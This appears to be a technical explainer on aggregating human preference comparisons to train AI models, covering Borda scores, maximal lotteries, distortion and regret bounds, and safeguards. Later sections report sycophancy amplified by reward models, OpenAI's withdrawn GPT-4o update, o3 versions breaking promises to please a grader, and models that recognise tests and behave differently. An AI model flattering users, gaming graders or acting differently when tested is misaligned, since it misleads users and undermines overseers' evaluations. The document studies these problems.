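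Huang and colleagues tested most directly whether representing cycles helps, because they ran one self-play algorithm with different preference models. On Arena-Hard, replacing Bradley-Terry with the General Preference Model raised the assistant's score only from 40.9% to 42.1%. The hybrid reached 46.8%, but with a different algorithm, which starts training with extra weight on the ordinary scores and gradually restores the cyclic part. When they used this combination to train a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-it, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 38.4% to 52.2%. Ordinary self-play with a Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent cycles, reached 48.8%, about three quarters of that improvement.

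### Is it acceptable to randomise?

In the three-response example, one user in six gets B, which 90% of judges consider worse than A. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but think people might welcome one for a small, repeated decision such as where to have lunch. An assistant's answers fall somewhere between these cases, because the win rates average out over millions of conversations, but somebody who asks one medical question gets only one draw. The objection is to deliberately keeping a response that most people like less than an available alternative, not to randomness, since assistants already sample their answers.

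Liu and colleagues see the mixing as an advantage. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium includes at least three responses, so it may preserve minority preferences. But it doesn't represent minorities in proportion to their size. When 51% of people prefer one of two answers, it always gives that answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no payoff that is a smooth, learnable function of the comparison probabilities can guarantee a unique equilibrium matching a chosen target policy, even when the Bradley-Terry formula holds, so a developer who wants answers in proportion to their support needs another method.

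### Near-copies can still change the mix

Exact clones do not distort the lottery. Five copies of C would share C's two-thirds probability, whereas they make B the Borda winner. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery, however close the copy is. If X beats Y 50.1% of the time, the lottery always picks X. Adding X′, a near-copy that beats X 50.1% of the time but loses to Y by the same margin, creates an evenly balanced cycle and raises Y's probability from zero to a third.

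The jump does little harm, because the developer could keep the old lottery and lose almost nothing in the worst case. If every comparison probability for the copy is within ε of the original's, the old lottery still wins at least 50% − ε of the time against the copy, and its results against everything else are unchanged. *Independence of Approximate Clones* finds similar failures in voting rules that handle perfect clones correctly. It suggests that full stability may be an unreasonable requirement, because some voters may rank one near-copy first and the other last.

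*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* extends the lottery to a set of plausible preference tables and proves that adding weaker clones, such as older versions of a model, doesn't affect it. The guarantee doesn't cover X′ because X′ beats the original.

### When a Condorcet winner exists

For many prompts, the randomised equilibrium may be a single response, because it always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters, using a model of preferences common in political science, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. In those cases, a developer could find the winner with a Condorcet method, without solving a game. The choice between the lottery and the Borda winner is then the old disagreement between Condorcet and Borda over whether a 90% majority should count for more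 than a 51% one, and randomisation doesn't settle it.

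## How far can the Borda winner be from what benefits people most?

The Borda winner can benefit people far less on average than another response, because a comparison records which response a judge prefers but not by how much. No method can always find the most beneficial response from comparisons alone. In the worst case, the Borda winner does worse than the maximal lottery. Typical losses may be much smaller, and developers could recover some of the missing information by asking judges slightly more detailed questions.

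### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains an assistant to help high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit, or utility, when the assistant mentions the grant, because they have to read past it. The other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant then changes average utility by

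0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

but it wins only 20% of comparisons. With just these two responses, the Borda rule, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery all leave the grant out.

More comparisons would not help. If the 20% gained only 1 unit each, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.6 and would still win 20% of comparisons. The two populations produce identical data, so any method must treat them alike and will be wrong about one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that turns comparisons into scores can always recover the order of the average utilities, even with unlimited data.

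The Borda order can differ from the order of average utilities even if a majority prefers the more beneficial response in every pair. In the earlier example, X narrowly beats both Y and Z, but Y has the highest Borda score. If the people who prefer X gain a great deal from it, X has the highest average utility.

### When Borda scores follow average utility

A judge's utility for a response can be split into the response's average utility across judges and that judge's personal deviation from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, Borda scores rank responses by average utility if the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one. In the college-aid example, the distributions differ. The deviation for mentioning the grant is −4.2 for most users and +16.8 for the rest, while the deviation for leaving it out is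 zero for everyone.

They also give a formula that shows what the Borda score does to strong preferences:

Borda(a) = E[F_z(u(a,z))]

Here u(a,z) is judge z's utility for response a, F_z(u) is the share of the pool that judge z values less than u, and E is the average over judges. Average utility is E[u(a,z)]. The Borda score, E[F_z(u(a,z))], replaces each judge's utility with a percentile. If every judge's utilities for the pool are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the percentile equals the utility, so the Borda score equals average utility. If the utilities follow a bell curve, moving a response from the middle to one standard deviation above it adds 34 percentage points, but moving it from two standard deviations to three adds only 2.

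This compression hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a few extreme judges. Suppose 99 users gain 1 unit from an accurate answer and one user loses 1,000. Average utility falls by about 9 units, so a developer who maximised it would drop the answer, even though 99% of people prefer it. Dropping it may be right if the loss is a serious injury, but probably not if it is anger at an unwelcome fact. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

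Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses, and cite the standard criticism that this rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. They also point out that average utility isn't the only reasonable goal. It treats a response worth 2 units to everyone the same as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half, but a developer who cares about equality would prefer the first.

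### A reward model trained on two goals

Different judging criteria can cause the same problem as different incomes. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, each paired with one safe and one unsafe response, and counted how often the models scored the unsafe one higher. They also measured how often the models agreed with judges about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

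| Reward model | Labels used in training | Preferred the unsafe response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored the unsafe response higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness labels alone. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response, so using it alone would not have solved the problem.

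The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Training makes it likely that a score drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. A wide range suggests that judges disagreed or used different criteria. The risk-averse version ranks each response by the score it would exceed 99% of the time, which is near the bottom of its range.

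The improvement came from this caution, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it used average scores. The experiment tested only reward models, not assistants trained with them. Caution also would not help in the college-aid example, because it penalises any response that people value very differently, including one that a minority badly needs.

Later work has applied similar caution to errors in the reward model itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution of possible rewards r for each response and derive a single cautious score:

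−t · log E[e^(−r/t)]

A smaller t makes the score more cautious. If r is equally likely to be 2 or −2, its average is 0, but the cautious score is −0.2 when t is 10, −1.3 when t is 1 and −1.9 when t is 0.1. The cautious score is meant to stop an assistant from exploiting responses that the reward model has overrated. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead wanted to detect disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data.

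Other researchers have stopped using one reward for everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit a separate reward model to each group of judges, and other methods that estimate an individual user's reward from a few choices. They add that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

### How large can the loss be?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a rule achieves from comparisons alone. A distortion of 5 means that, for some population, another choice would have given people five times as much utility on average.

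They assume that each judge's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a judge prefers a to b with probability

σ(η · (u(a) − u(b)))

This applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each judge separately, so judges can still disagree. η measures how reliably judges choose the response that is better for them. When η is 10, a judge who values one response 0.1 more than another picks it 73% of the time. If the difference is 1, the judge almost never picks the worse response.

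Noisier judges (those with lower η) make the problem easier, because they make more mistakes when they care less. In the college-aid example, give each user a utility of 0 for the response they like less. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1 to 20% of users, and leaving it out is worth 0.05 to the other 80%. When η is 5, mentioning the grant wins 55% of comparisons. The high-income users barely care and choose almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel out, while the low-income users almost always vote for the grant. When η is 20, mentioning the grant wins only 42%, because the majority's weak preference decides the result. The assistant then leaves the grant out, which gives users an average utility of 0.04, when mentioning it would give them 0.20.

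Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each judge makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about η/2 unless η is small. The maximal lottery achieves exactly this. For the Borda winner, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of the same expression, and show that its distortion is at least about η when η is large.

| η | Chance of picking the better response when it is worth 0.1 more | Maximal lottery's distortion | Upper limit for the Borda winner |
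|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.0 | 100 |

The factor η/2 comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Near an even split, a judge's probability of choosing the higher-utility option rises at a rate of η/4 per unit of utility difference, but a full difference of 1 can raise it by at most one half. Per unit of utility, a weak preference can therefore count up to η/2 times as much as a strong one.

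To prove that no rule can do better, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons give no information about which response is best. For η = 10, suppose 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's weak one, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other, but a rule that uses only the comparisons can pick it only by chance.

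The Borda winner can fall further short of the most beneficial response than the maximal lottery can. The maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with that response, so the curve relating differences in benefit to choice probabilities can distort the result only once. The Borda rule compares the two responses only through their results against the pool, and the curve can distort both results.

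These bounds don't cover the three-response example, because its preferences are slightly more circular than judges who followed this formula could produce.

### How the penalty can make it worse

So far we have assumed that the assistant can write whatever scores highest. In practice, the KL penalty keeps it close to its starting model, so it may not be able to produce the best response. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of ordinary reward-model training can then grow exponentially with η.

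Suppose an assistant can give a full answer, a short answer or a joke, and η is again 10. Nearly all users value the full answer at 1, the short answer at 0.1 and the joke at 0. One user in a thousand values only the joke, at 1. If almost every comparison that judges see includes a full answer, both alternatives nearly always lose to it, but the joke wins 0.10% of the time, mostly because of the few users who value it, and the short answer wins only 0.06%. The reward model therefore scores the joke above the short answer.

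This would do no harm if the assistant could learn to give full answers, which score highest. But suppose the starting model almost never gives a full answer and otherwise splits evenly between short answers and jokes. The penalty keeps full answers rare, so the assistant chooses between the other two and tells jokes. Average utility is then about 0.001. Short answers would have provided 0.1, and 73% of users prefer the short answer to the joke.

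The maximal lottery's guarantee still holds under the penalty, whatever the starting model. But it compares the assistant only with policies that stay equally close to that model, so it doesn't count any utility lost because the starting model was poor.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting model writes. They show that when reward-model training caps the rewards, distortion is on the order of ηB, up to logarithmic factors, for a representative range of penalty strengths. Here B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model's output. When the two distributions match, distortion is on the order of η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers can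 therefore avoid the exponential case by having judges compare responses drawn from the starting model, as is already common practice.

Gölz and colleagues also show that distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed η, if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. They raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

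### Why typical losses may be smaller

The worst cases require an unusual population, in which a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for people with similar tastes. Suppose the best shared response gives them an average utility of 0.80, and giving each person their own favourite would raise the average to 0.82. With η = 10 and enough data, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to give them at least 0.72. Its distortion is then at most 1.11, far below the worst case of 5.

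They also measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on those comparisons, and used held-out ratings to measure how much people benefited. For the group that fared worst, an ordinary equilibrium policy had an average distortion of 1.28. Real preferences can therefore produce losses far below the theoretical limit, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among AI responses.

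Brodkey and colleagues reduced the figure to 1.08 with a policy that responds differently to different groups, which may overlap. In the college-aid example, an assistant that knew users' incomes could mention the grant only to those who benefit. Average utility would rise by 4.0, compared with 3.2 if it told everyone. The developer must know which groups each user belongs to, both during and after training. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the worst case is as bad as before.

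It is also hard to tell how well judges notice differences between options. An even split may come from judges who hardly notice a difference or from judges who notice it clearly but strongly disagree about which option is better, and one vote per judge cannot distinguish these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a similar ambiguity, in which disagreement may reflect lasting differences between judges or forced choices by judges with no clear preference.

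### What richer questions would recover

One option is to ask each user for more than one comparison. In the population where every pair splits 50–50, suppose each user compares the special response with two others, and that a user's choices are independent given their utilities. The special response wins both comparisons or loses both for 52.5% of users, compared with 50% for any other response. This difference shows that opinions about the special response are unusually strong. A third comparison would show whether the minority loves or hates it, because it would win all three for 15.0% of users and lose all three for 13.8%.

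Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda rule and the maximal lottery have the same minimum distortion however many comparisons each judge makes, because both depend only on the totals for each pair. A developer would need a new rule to use the extra information from multiple comparisons by the same judge.

With stronger assumptions, a developer can learn more from the same questions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that a judge's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that every judge's weight vector has the same length. Judges may care about different things, but they all care equally overall. If the developer can ask about every possible combination of feature differences, one comparison per judge is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to show how evenly people benefit. Two comparisons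 per judge would reveal the full distribution of preferences, as would one comparison in which the judge also says whether the preference is strong. Many datasets already record such ratings.

Best-of-three choices reveal which responses appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution, and proves that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal how the utilities of different responses are correlated. Suppose three responses have the same average utility, so every pair splits evenly. One response wins about half of the three-way choices if the other two are near-copies, but only a third of them if all three utilities are uncorrelated and vary equally. Distributional preference learning avoids this problem only by assuming that the utilities of the two responses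 being compared are independent.

Under this model, a developer doesn't need best-of-three choices to rank responses by average utility, though they would help predict what else a user will like. A bell curve is symmetric, so a majority always prefers the response with the higher average. The bell-curve assumption rules out cases like the college-aid example, where a small group gains far more than anyone else loses.

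Response times address that example more directly, because people tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is greater. With a threshold of 1, a user who loses 1 unit from the grant information takes 0.76 units of time to decide on average, and a user who gains 20 takes 0.05. By giving quick choices more weight, a developer can correctly estimate the average difference in utility from one anonymous choice per person.

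Echenique and colleagues tested this on people's choices between payments at different times. Their method did as well as one given the threshold in advance, while an estimate from the choices alone remained biased even with unlimited data. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A developer would also have to separate time spent deciding from time spent reading, which may be most of the total for long AI responses. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

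Even anonymous data could therefore be enough in principle, if it recorded more than choices. With choices alone, anonymity is a serious obstacle. According to Echenique and colleagues' summary, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about who made each choice, a method must give up either efficient use of data or the guarantee of eventually reaching the right answer.

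A developer can also ask people directly how much a better response is worth. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one response with another. They wanted to capture how much more some prompts matter than others, not to combine different people's preferences. For example, a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt but has slightly worse wording on two others loses two of the three comparisons, although most people would consider it better.

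Labellers reported that naming an amount took only about 6% to 10% longer than making a simple choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, and assistants trained on the amounts did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. But the payments were hypothetical, and the same sum can mean different things to different people, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. This stops people who name large sums from dominating, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake overall, which is false if some students can afford college only with the grant.

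## What would a regret bound secure for a deployed assistant?

A regret bound guarantees that, over enough rounds, a learner's responses will on average score nearly as well as the Borda winner. This holds even when preferences form cycles and, for some algorithms, when preferences change. But the bound doesn't rule out rare harmful answers, flattery that judges enjoy, or errors that judges miss. For a large assistant, reaching even the average guarantee would take far more comparisons than developers collect. Developers therefore need other safeguards, almost all of which they also need with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

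### What the guarantee covers

When total regret grows like T^(2/3), average regret per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/3). The share of rounds in which the learner picks a clearly lower-scoring response therefore falls towards zero. In the three-response example, the learner would end up choosing A in almost every round, even though the preferences form a cycle.

Under the regret bound that Saha and colleagues prove for Dueling-EXP3, a learner choosing among 8 responses needs about 3.6 billion rounds to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.02 per round. Its actual regret may well fall to that level sooner, because the bound covers the worst case.

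That bound is also on expected regret, an average over possible runs of the algorithm, whereas a developer runs it only once. Saha and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that holds for a single run with any chosen probability, such as 99%. To get it, they modify the algorithm slightly by adding a bonus for options it rarely draws, and regret grows at the same rate apart from logarithmic factors.

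### New prompts and unlimited responses

These theorems assume a fixed list of options, which suits a developer choosing among eight versions of an assistant. But a deployed assistant constantly receives new prompts, each with its own set of possible responses. If the learner treated every prompt as a separate problem, most problems would end after one round. It has to carry over what it learns from one prompt to the next, which requires describing prompts and responses by shared features.

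An unlimited number of responses is not a serious obstacle. Wu and colleagues note that their algorithm can handle infinitely many options by exploring a finite set that comes close to every possible list of features. The number of features, d, matters more. After T rounds, their bound on average regret per round is about (d²/T)^(1/3), which falls below 1 only when T exceeds d². Until then, the bound is of no use to the developer, because regret can't be much higher than 1 per round.

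Language models with about eight billion parameters often represent a text as a list of 4,096 numbers. If a developer used these numbers as features, d² would be about 17 million comparisons, ten times the 1.7 million Chatbot Arena votes that Sun and colleagues cite. The table shows how many comparisons each level of average regret would require, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is for a learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry formula and has regret of about d√T.

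| Guaranteed average regret per round | Borda learner | Bradley-Terry learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 million | 17 million |
| 0.1 | 17 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 0.02 | 2.1 trillion | 42 billion |

Even these figures are optimistic. The algorithm starts with random comparisons and needs more of them if the features vary little in some direction. Wu and colleagues treat this minimum variation as a constant, but it can be at most 1/d because they also limit the length of each feature vector to 1. With that included, the opening phase alone takes on the order of d³ comparisons, or 69 billion.

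Real reward models learn useful rankings from far less data, probably because judges' choices depend on only a few of the many ways texts can differ. But the evidence comes from testing the models, not from a regret bound.

The features will also be imperfect. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies ordinary bandits whose rewards differ from a linear formula by up to ε. With d features, the regret bound then includes a term of about ε√d per round, ignoring a logarithmic factor, that more data doesn't reduce. If 4,096 features predict rewards to within 0.01, the average shortfall could still be 0.64, since √4,096 is 64. For some sets of 4,096 features, finding an option within 2ε of the best would take more than 10^55 trials.

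Lattimore and colleagues point out that this problem disappears if the only aim is to predict rewards for random examples like those in the training data. It arises when the learner searches for the option with the highest reward, because the formula may be most wrong about that option. So a reward model, whether its scores are Borda or Bradley-Terry, can predict new votes well and still mislead an assistant that trains against it.

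Mehta and colleagues prove a guarantee for the worst prompt, but it doesn't allow for cycles and weakens quickly as features are added. For one standard class of smooth reward functions, their bound is proportional to (log T)^(d+1) / √T. With only ten features for the prompt and response together, this expression doesn't fall below 1 until T reaches about 10^44.

### Users who react to the assistant

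Users may adapt to an assistant, but the guarantees for changing preferences don't cover changes that the learner causes. Suppose users initially prefer a candid answer to a flattering one 60% of the time, but after weeks of flattery they prefer the flattering one 70% of the time. An assistant that flattered them from the start would have regret in the early weeks and none afterwards. Regret compares it with an assistant that gives candid answers to users already used to flattery, not with one that was candid all along.

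Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the learner's choices. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's result with the result it would have had if it had used the best option from the start and the environment had reacted to that. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret shrinks to zero if reactions may depend on the whole history. In their example, one bad first choice causes a loss in every later round, yet ordinary regret is zero because every option then does equally badly.

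A guarantee is possible if reactions depend only on the last few rounds. The learner keeps each option for a batch of rounds, so that most of the batch reflects the environment's reaction to that option alone. For an ordinary bandit, this raises the regret rate from √T to T^(2/3). If the same method worked for a Borda learner, its regret rate would rise from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4). Batching would not help with habits that last for months.

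### Who sees the poor responses?

A Borda learner may need to compare good responses with bad ones for as long as it explores. If it explores on real users, it might show some of them a wrong medical answer to measure which of two good answers beats it more often.

Paid labelling before release avoids this, because annotators know they are comparing drafts and don't act on the advice. They still have to read the bad responses, which can be distressing if those are violent or abusive. During paid labelling, the developer mainly cares how good the final choice is, so total regret is the wrong measure. With 8 responses, about 20,000 comparisons would reduce the final choice's shortfall to roughly 0.02, ignoring constants. But the scores would reflect the annotators' preferences, which may differ from the users'.

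### How an average can hide rare harm

Suppose one of eight versions of an assistant matches the best version except that it gives a dangerous answer to 1% of prompts. Even if it loses every comparison on those prompts, its Borda score falls by at most 0.01. In the earlier example with 8 options and a million rounds, the average regret was 0.02 per round, ignoring constants. A learner that picked the flawed version as both options in every round would have no more regret than that.

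Comparisons are an inefficient way to find this flaw. Measuring a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons for each version, whereas a reviewer who can recognise dangerous answers would have a 95% chance of finding one among 300 random responses. Comparisons also give a fatal dosing error no more weight than a clumsy sentence.

The harm can also fall on one group. An average regret of 0.02 could mean that 96% of users get the best response and the other 4% get responses that fall short by a total of 0.5 per round. If those 4% write in a language that few judges can read, the developer might not notice.

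Direct testing can also miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each asked one question, a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen 500 times a week, but a test of 10,000 answers would have only a 1% chance of finding it. To predict such failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the scale of the test.

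### Approval and flattery

A Borda score measures how often judges approve of a response, and people sometimes approve of flattery. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, people in the UK and US talked to two anonymous AI models and chose the one they preferred. The data run to June 2026 and include 50,769 decisive votes. Prolific estimated how much a one-standard-deviation advantage in various qualities raises the odds of winning. The within-model figures adjust for each model's overall strength.

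| Quality | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, within model | Win rate implied by the within-model figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56.1% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 52.8% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49.0% |

About 60% of the pooled effect of sycophancy arises because weaker models are also more sycophantic. The remaining effect is small but persists when Prolific controls for substance. Substance matters more, so training on these votes should still mostly improve the assistant. The exact figures depend on language models' ratings of the conversations for sycophancy and substance.

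When two responses are equally substantive, the more flattering one tends to have the higher Borda score. A learner with no regret would choose it every time, and more data would only make that choice more reliable.

Training can make a model much more likely to give an answer that judges only slightly prefer. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the starting model is equally likely to agree or to correct the user. If judges prefer the agreeing answer 52.8% of the time, its Bradley-Terry score is 0.11 higher. With β = 0.1, training raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 76%. Borda scores against an even mix of the two answers would raise it to only 57% at the same β, but with a small enough β they would raise it just as much.

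Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

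ChatGPT had this problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

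Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later.

If users preferred the new version, as those trials suggested, a Borda learner choosing between the two versions would also have picked it. OpenAI did not use a Borda learner, however, and a thumbs-up is a rating rather than a comparison.

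### Learning to please the grader

A dueling bandit chooses between fixed options, whereas an assistant in training can learn about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed.

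Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In separate coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

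The experiment shows why low regret in training is weak evidence about an assistant's behaviour elsewhere. As long as the judges reward what the developer wants, an assistant that tries to please them behaves just like one that shares the developer's aims. The two may behave differently when no judge is present or when the judge is wrong. The experiment's training was for capabilities, not on pairwise preferences, so it doesn't show that Borda rewards would have the same effect.

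### Judges who misreport

The misreporting that Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about can backfire. In the three-response example, suppose judges who rank C first and B last claim to prefer B to A. For every 10% of judges who do this, A's score falls by 0.05 and B's rises by 0.05, while C's stays at 0.50. At 30% all three responses tie, and beyond that the response these judges like least, B, wins.

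They can succeed with help from judges who rank B first but prefer C to A. If 25% of judges falsely put B above A and another 10% falsely put C above B, the scores become 0.55 for C, 0.525 for A and 0.425 for B.

A regret bound offers little protection against judges who misreport their preferences. Hu and colleagues' bound allows for a limited total amount of altered feedback, so a short campaign of misreporting would do limited damage. But if the same share of judges misreport in every round, the learner cannot distinguish their votes from honest ones, and it will find the Borda winner of the reported preferences.

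Changing the voting rule doesn't solve this either. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method that never gives any of its k labellers a reason to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem of voting theory, by which such a method must either always follow one particular labeller or always choose between the same two options. InstructGPT had about 40 labellers, so such a method could guarantee at most 2.5% of the best possible average benefit.

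Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in an existing method without this property, one labeller can almost completely ruin the result by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. As a partial remedy, they estimate each labeller's feature weights separately and take the median of each weight, which limits the effect of exaggeration. But one term in their error bound grows like √(d/k) for d features and k labellers, so it is small only when there are many more labellers than features.

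### Judges who cannot check the work

Honest judges can also be wrong. Suppose 20% of judges notice the error in a flawed answer and always choose the correct one instead, while the other 80% find the flawed answer convincing and choose it 65% of the time. The correct answer then wins only 48% of comparisons. Collecting more votes from the same population would only measure that percentage more precisely.

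Users are good judges of some things, such as whether an answer addresses their own situation, which a hired annotator might miss. Prolific found that answers that did so won more often, with an odds ratio of 1.21. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Prolific's data also showed that responses with better-calibrated confidence were slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91. Reasoning models got top scores for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, yet ranked in the bottom half by people's votes.

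Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges may favour agreement partly because they share the user's misconception. If so, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture.

### Safeguards to add

A developer can add a separate constraint for dangerous answers, such as removing every response that fails a safety check before looking for the Borda winner, so that popularity can't outweigh the danger. But removing a response can change the winner among the rest. If B fails the check in the three-response example and the developer drops it altogether, C wins, because 60% of judges prefer C to A. If B stays in the pool only as an opponent, A still wins. The developer would then have to get comparisons with B from paid annotators, since users should never see it.

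A penalty can work better for behaviour that is a matter of degree. Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and calculate the smallest amount that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, with Bradley-Terry rewards, that amount is 0.11, and it brings agreement back from 76% to 50%. The penalty therefore doesn't remove the sycophancy the model had before training. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the assistant may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

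Tail-risk measures assess the worst outcomes instead of the average. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues apply to the whole assistant before release. The risk-averse scoring of Siththaranjan and colleagues works on individual responses, but it relies on disagreement in the data, so it can't detect a danger that no judge noticed.

For errors that most judges miss, developers need labels from experts or from automatic checks, such as software tests and proof checkers. They should not simply add these labels to the pool of ordinary votes, because in the example with 20% informed judges, the pool already included the informed votes and the wrong answer still won. Automatic checks leave less room for flattery, but an assistant can learn to exploit a flawed check just as it can a flawed judge. Developers can look for this with tests like those of Højmark and colleagues, although some models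 recognise such tests and change their behaviour.

Monitoring after release covers problems that earlier tests missed, including changes in what users want. OpenAI detected the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days through monitoring, and returning to the old version took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy to its launch tests, planned trials with volunteers, and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials look good. Slow changes in users' habits, or errors that users never discover, would be much harder to catch through monitoring.

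A Bradley-Terry system needs all of these safeguards just as much, because the problems come from the votes, the judges and the use of averages, not from how the developer fits the scores. The main difference is that a Borda learner may have to keep showing bad responses to live users, so protecting them from exploration matters more than with a learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry formula.
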